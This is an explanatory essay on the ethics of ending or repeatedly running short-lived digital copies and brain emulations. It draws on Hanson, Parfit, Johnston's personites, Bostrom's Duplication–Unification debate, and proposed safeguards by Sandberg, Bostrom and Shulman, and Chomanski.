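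Robin Hanson expects an economy of emulated people, or "ems", to use short-lived copies on a huge scale. According to the summary of his book *The Age of Em*, most ems would be temporary copies deleted after one short task. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson imagines an em that makes a thousand copies of itself every day, only one of which continues to the next day. The em remembers a life of leisure, although its copies spend well over 99% of their time working.

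Some tasks would depend on the copy ending. Suppose a leader says the country must go to war for reasons that must stay secret. A copy of you could enter a sealed computer, hear the reasons and send out a single message saying whether they were good. The copy would then end, so it couldn't reveal them. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector, which would search private computers for crimes and forget everything except its verdict.

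Hanson explains how the copies might feel about this by comparing them with someone who takes a drug at the start of a party that will stop her from remembering it. Near the end of the evening, she could think that she is about to die, because the person who wakes tomorrow will remember none of this, or that she will go on tomorrow and just won't remember what she did. A short-term copy can likewise see itself as a new creature with a horribly short life, or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part.

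Hanson predicts that ems will adopt the second attitude because it helps them get along. He may be right, but that is no reason to think the attitude is correct. Employers would select for copies that didn't mind ending, whether or not the attitude was correct.

The two cases also differ in what survives. The woman wakes up the next morning with the same brain that was at the party, and she may have a hangover and a bruise from it. When a copy ends, nothing that went through its task survives. The original lives on, but it split from the copy before the task began and took no part in it.

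Parfit discusses a real case that narrows this gap. Some sleeping pills leave people awake for an hour but erase their memory of the second half. Parfit had taken such pills, and he describes the forgotten half-hour as a psychological branch line. The man who woke up would be continuous with him as he was before that half-hour, but not as he was during it. If he solved a problem in that time, it was useless to form an intention to act on the solution later. He had to write himself a letter, as he would to another person, and he once found such a letter under his razor.

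This has the same psychological structure as the case of Hanson's copy. The person who goes on has everything from before the split and nothing from after it. The remaining differences are bodily, and Parfit thinks bodily continuity matters little. So on his view, a copy about to end should find real comfort in the original's survival. If the copy wants to see its daughter grow up, for example, the original will be there to see it and has the same love for her.

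McMahan's approach is less comforting because it compares ending the copy with what the copy would otherwise have had. Left running, the copy could have had good years, to which it had ties of 0.9. The original's life doesn't replace those years any more than one twin's life replaces the other's. Parfit gives the copy a reason not to despair, but the operators still have to explain why they took away a good future, and they can't cite the original's survival if the original died in the scan.

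### Short-lived beings inside every life

If it can be wrong to end a short-lived copy for someone else's benefit, ordinary life may contain a vast number of similar wrongs. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised this difficulty in papers from 2016 and 2017. On many views of how things persist, a person who lives from 1980 to 2060 shares her body and thoughts with countless shorter-lived beings, which Johnston calls *personites*. One began when she did and ends tonight, while another began on her tenth birthday and will end next year.

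While it exists, a personite has the same experiences, wishes and reasoning as the person it overlaps. If those features give her moral status, they seem to give the personite moral status too. In that case, people constantly mistreat personites. A student who spends a miserable year learning a language so that she can use it for the next twenty years imposes that year on a personite that will end before the benefits arrive. A judge who jails a man for an old crime also jails personites that began after the crime.

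There are several ways out, though each has a price.

- We can deny that personites exist. Johnston thinks this is hard for anyone who regards a person as nothing more than a series of suitably linked physical or mental events, because a shorter series is just as real.
- We can say that only the longest-lived being in each series counts. But then whether something matters today could depend on whether it is going to continue tomorrow, which seems to have nothing to do with what it is like now.
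- We can count each experience once, however many beings share it. This stops a single toothache from turning into millions of toothaches. It doesn't explain why a personite may be made to work for a reward it will never get.

The problem bears on Hanson's copies because his second attitude treats a copy like a personite, a part of something larger that goes on. But a copy that ends after an hour isn't part of any longer run of experience, unless we count the original's life before the split. If we don't count it, anyone who dismisses personites because they belong to longer-lived people can't dismiss the copy for the same reason.

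Johnston's problem also differs from Strawson's claim that selves are short-lived. Strawson's selves follow one another, whereas personites overlap, so there are far more personites.

### Running the same ten minutes again

A reset copy that starts from the same file and receives the same inputs will do exactly what it did before, provided its computer adds nothing random. If the copy is in pain for ten minutes, it isn't obvious that running it again adds a second ten minutes of pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, names the two possible answers. *Duplication* is the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences that are exactly alike, and *unification* is the view that they have only one.

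Bostrom defends Duplication partly by its moral consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no further pain, and torturing someone would add none if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance has produced every possible brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then ever cause any pain, which Bostrom finds absurd.

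He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some scientists will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. If the true value is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, far more of them will see 2.7 than 3.1, which is why seeing 2.7 is evidence that the value is 2.7. But if exactly similar experiences counted only once, each possible experience of seeing 3.1 would occur just as often as each possible experience of seeing 2.7, and a reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

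Under Unification, whether your brain produces experience would also depend on what state distant strangers' brains are in. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when its state again matched another brain's.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap their parts one by one until each brain's matter has moved to the other side. No single swap moves you across the table, yet you seem to end up on the far side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could still be two experiences at every stage, one for each brain.

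His own argument has a weakness too. An infinite universe would already contain infinite pain, so one more pain wouldn't increase the total under Duplication either. Ethics in such a universe needs some further revision whichever view is right. But under Duplication we can still say that we caused this pain here, which we can't say under Unification.

Bostrom then asks how one experience becomes two. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise and slipping insulation into the cut. The current was already flowing in parallel, so the only change is that neither half can now make up for a fault in the other. He concludes that one mind becomes two at this point. If the insulation is only partly reliable, or if the computer's parts work correctly only with some probability, he thinks there may be a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind, which would feel exactly the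 same as a whole one.

This gives critics of Chalmers's fading argument another option. As chips replaced Joe's neurons, the quantity of his experience might shrink while the uniforms still looked bright red to him, so he would not be mistaken about how they looked. Bostrom says that this undermines one argument for Chalmers's principle but doesn't show that the principle is false. It is hard to grasp what 0.3 of a pain amounts to. Bostrom answers that it is less pain in the same sense that one person suffering is less pain than two people suffering.

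Bostrom and Shulman extend Duplication to repeated runs. They say that, all else being equal, two independent runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, even on the same computer.

The practical difference is very large. Suppose a company runs a copy for the same ten minutes a million times, and there is a 10% chance that the copy is conscious.

| | If runs add up | If identical runs count once |
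|---|---|---|
| Experience if the program is conscious | 10 million minutes, or about 19 years | 10 minutes |
| Expected experience, at 10% | about 1.9 years | 1 minute |

Identical programs are presumably all conscious or all not, so the expected total averages a 90% chance of no experience at all and a 10% chance of 19 years of it. Even someone who doubts Duplication would have to put its probability below about 1 in 700 to bring the expected total below one day. Unification covers only experiences that are exactly alike, so if each run began with a different greeting, the runs would add up from then on even under Unification.

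Minutes here are measured as the copy experiences them. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same computation twice as fast gives the same experience in half the time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open questions whether the value of an experience depends on clock time or felt time, and whether a pain counts for less in a being with a lower degree of consciousness.

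Under Duplication, stopping one of two identical copies ends a stream of experience, and if that stream was pleasant, there will be less pleasure. But the total amount of experience doesn't settle what is lost, because the other copy still has every memory and plan that the stopped one had. Even Hanson's missing hour would be intact in that copy. Stopping the last copy would be different, because its plans would end with it.

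### Safeguards and their critics

Sandberg proposed some of the earliest rules for emulations in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*. He starts by presuming, in a passage BioEdge quotes, that an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original had. A laboratory would therefore treat an emulated mouse as carefully as a living one.

Giving a person's emulation the same protection as the person creates problems. In a passage quoted by MercatorNet, Sandberg says that if doctors may not pull the plug on a person, operators may not do so to that person's emulation. A virus or a bad scan could then leave many damaged emulations that nobody was allowed to switch off. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has also asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time so that they can interact with people in the outside world. Without that right, an operator could pause a copy forever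 without breaking a ban on deletion.

Bostrom and Shulman's most concrete proposal is to save the full state of each instance of the most advanced AI systems when it ends, so that someone could revive it later and give it a better life. Where that is too expensive, developers could keep enough to reconstruct the state, such as the starting file, the random seeds and the inputs. They suggest that spending around 0.1% of the running budget on this may be reasonable. The same method would suit software copies well, because a million identical runs would need only one starting file and one record of inputs.

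Saving the final state turns deletion into a pause if somebody eventually restarts the copy. This would protect most of what a reset copy has to lose, but much less of what matters for a past-less copy, which has few ties to whoever wakes up. Storage also creates the risk that a thief could run the file. Bostrom and Shulman say that with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping.

They would also require a digital mind's informed consent to work, if it can give it, but they don't think consent is enough. Makers could engineer a mind to agree to anything, or one unusually compliant person could make a million copies of himself, who could become an exploited underclass. Hanson's temporary workers come close to this. Unlike a reset copy, which would at least remember agreeing before the split, a copy with no memory of its past would find itself at work without remembering any agreement,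 and its makers could hardly treat the original's consent as its own.

Bostrom and Shulman want large AI organisations to appoint someone to represent digital minds. They also want government regulation eventually, but in 2023 they thought it was too early to call for it. They warned the most conscientious developers against adopting rules so burdensome that they fell behind, and preferred that developers act together. But every developer could use the risk of falling behind as a reason to wait.

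Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, agrees with Sandberg that emulations, which he calls sims, would be extraordinarily vulnerable. Anyone with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy them. Sandberg proposes giving emulations strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption and tamper-resistant chips. Chomanski doubts that these protections would work, arguing that the people who enforce them would be no better than the people they restrain. He cites studies that found no benefit to children from mandatory reporting and child protection investigations, and notes how hard it is to show that research ethics boards protect anyone.

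He would prefer competition. Sims that earn money could choose which agency to pay for protection or which country to belong to, and leave if the service was poor. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated sims, since each one would be a possible customer.

Chomanski offers this as a sketch, and it suits long-lived emulations much better than copies without memory. A copy that exists for ten minutes has no time to compare agencies. A copy that records no memories could leave a bad agency and sign up with it again the next day. Chomanski suggests that people who expect to survive as emulations could hire an agency before the scan. But Hanson's worker profits from the labour of its own short-lived copies, so it may not choose their agency carefully.

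For simulated animals, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. A memory-less copy would probably need the same arrangement. He admits that the people suing would have a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in its happening, and suggests that liability insurers might keep that in check. An outsider would also need evidence. A copy that had forgotten its treatment could not provide any, so the case would depend on the operator's records.
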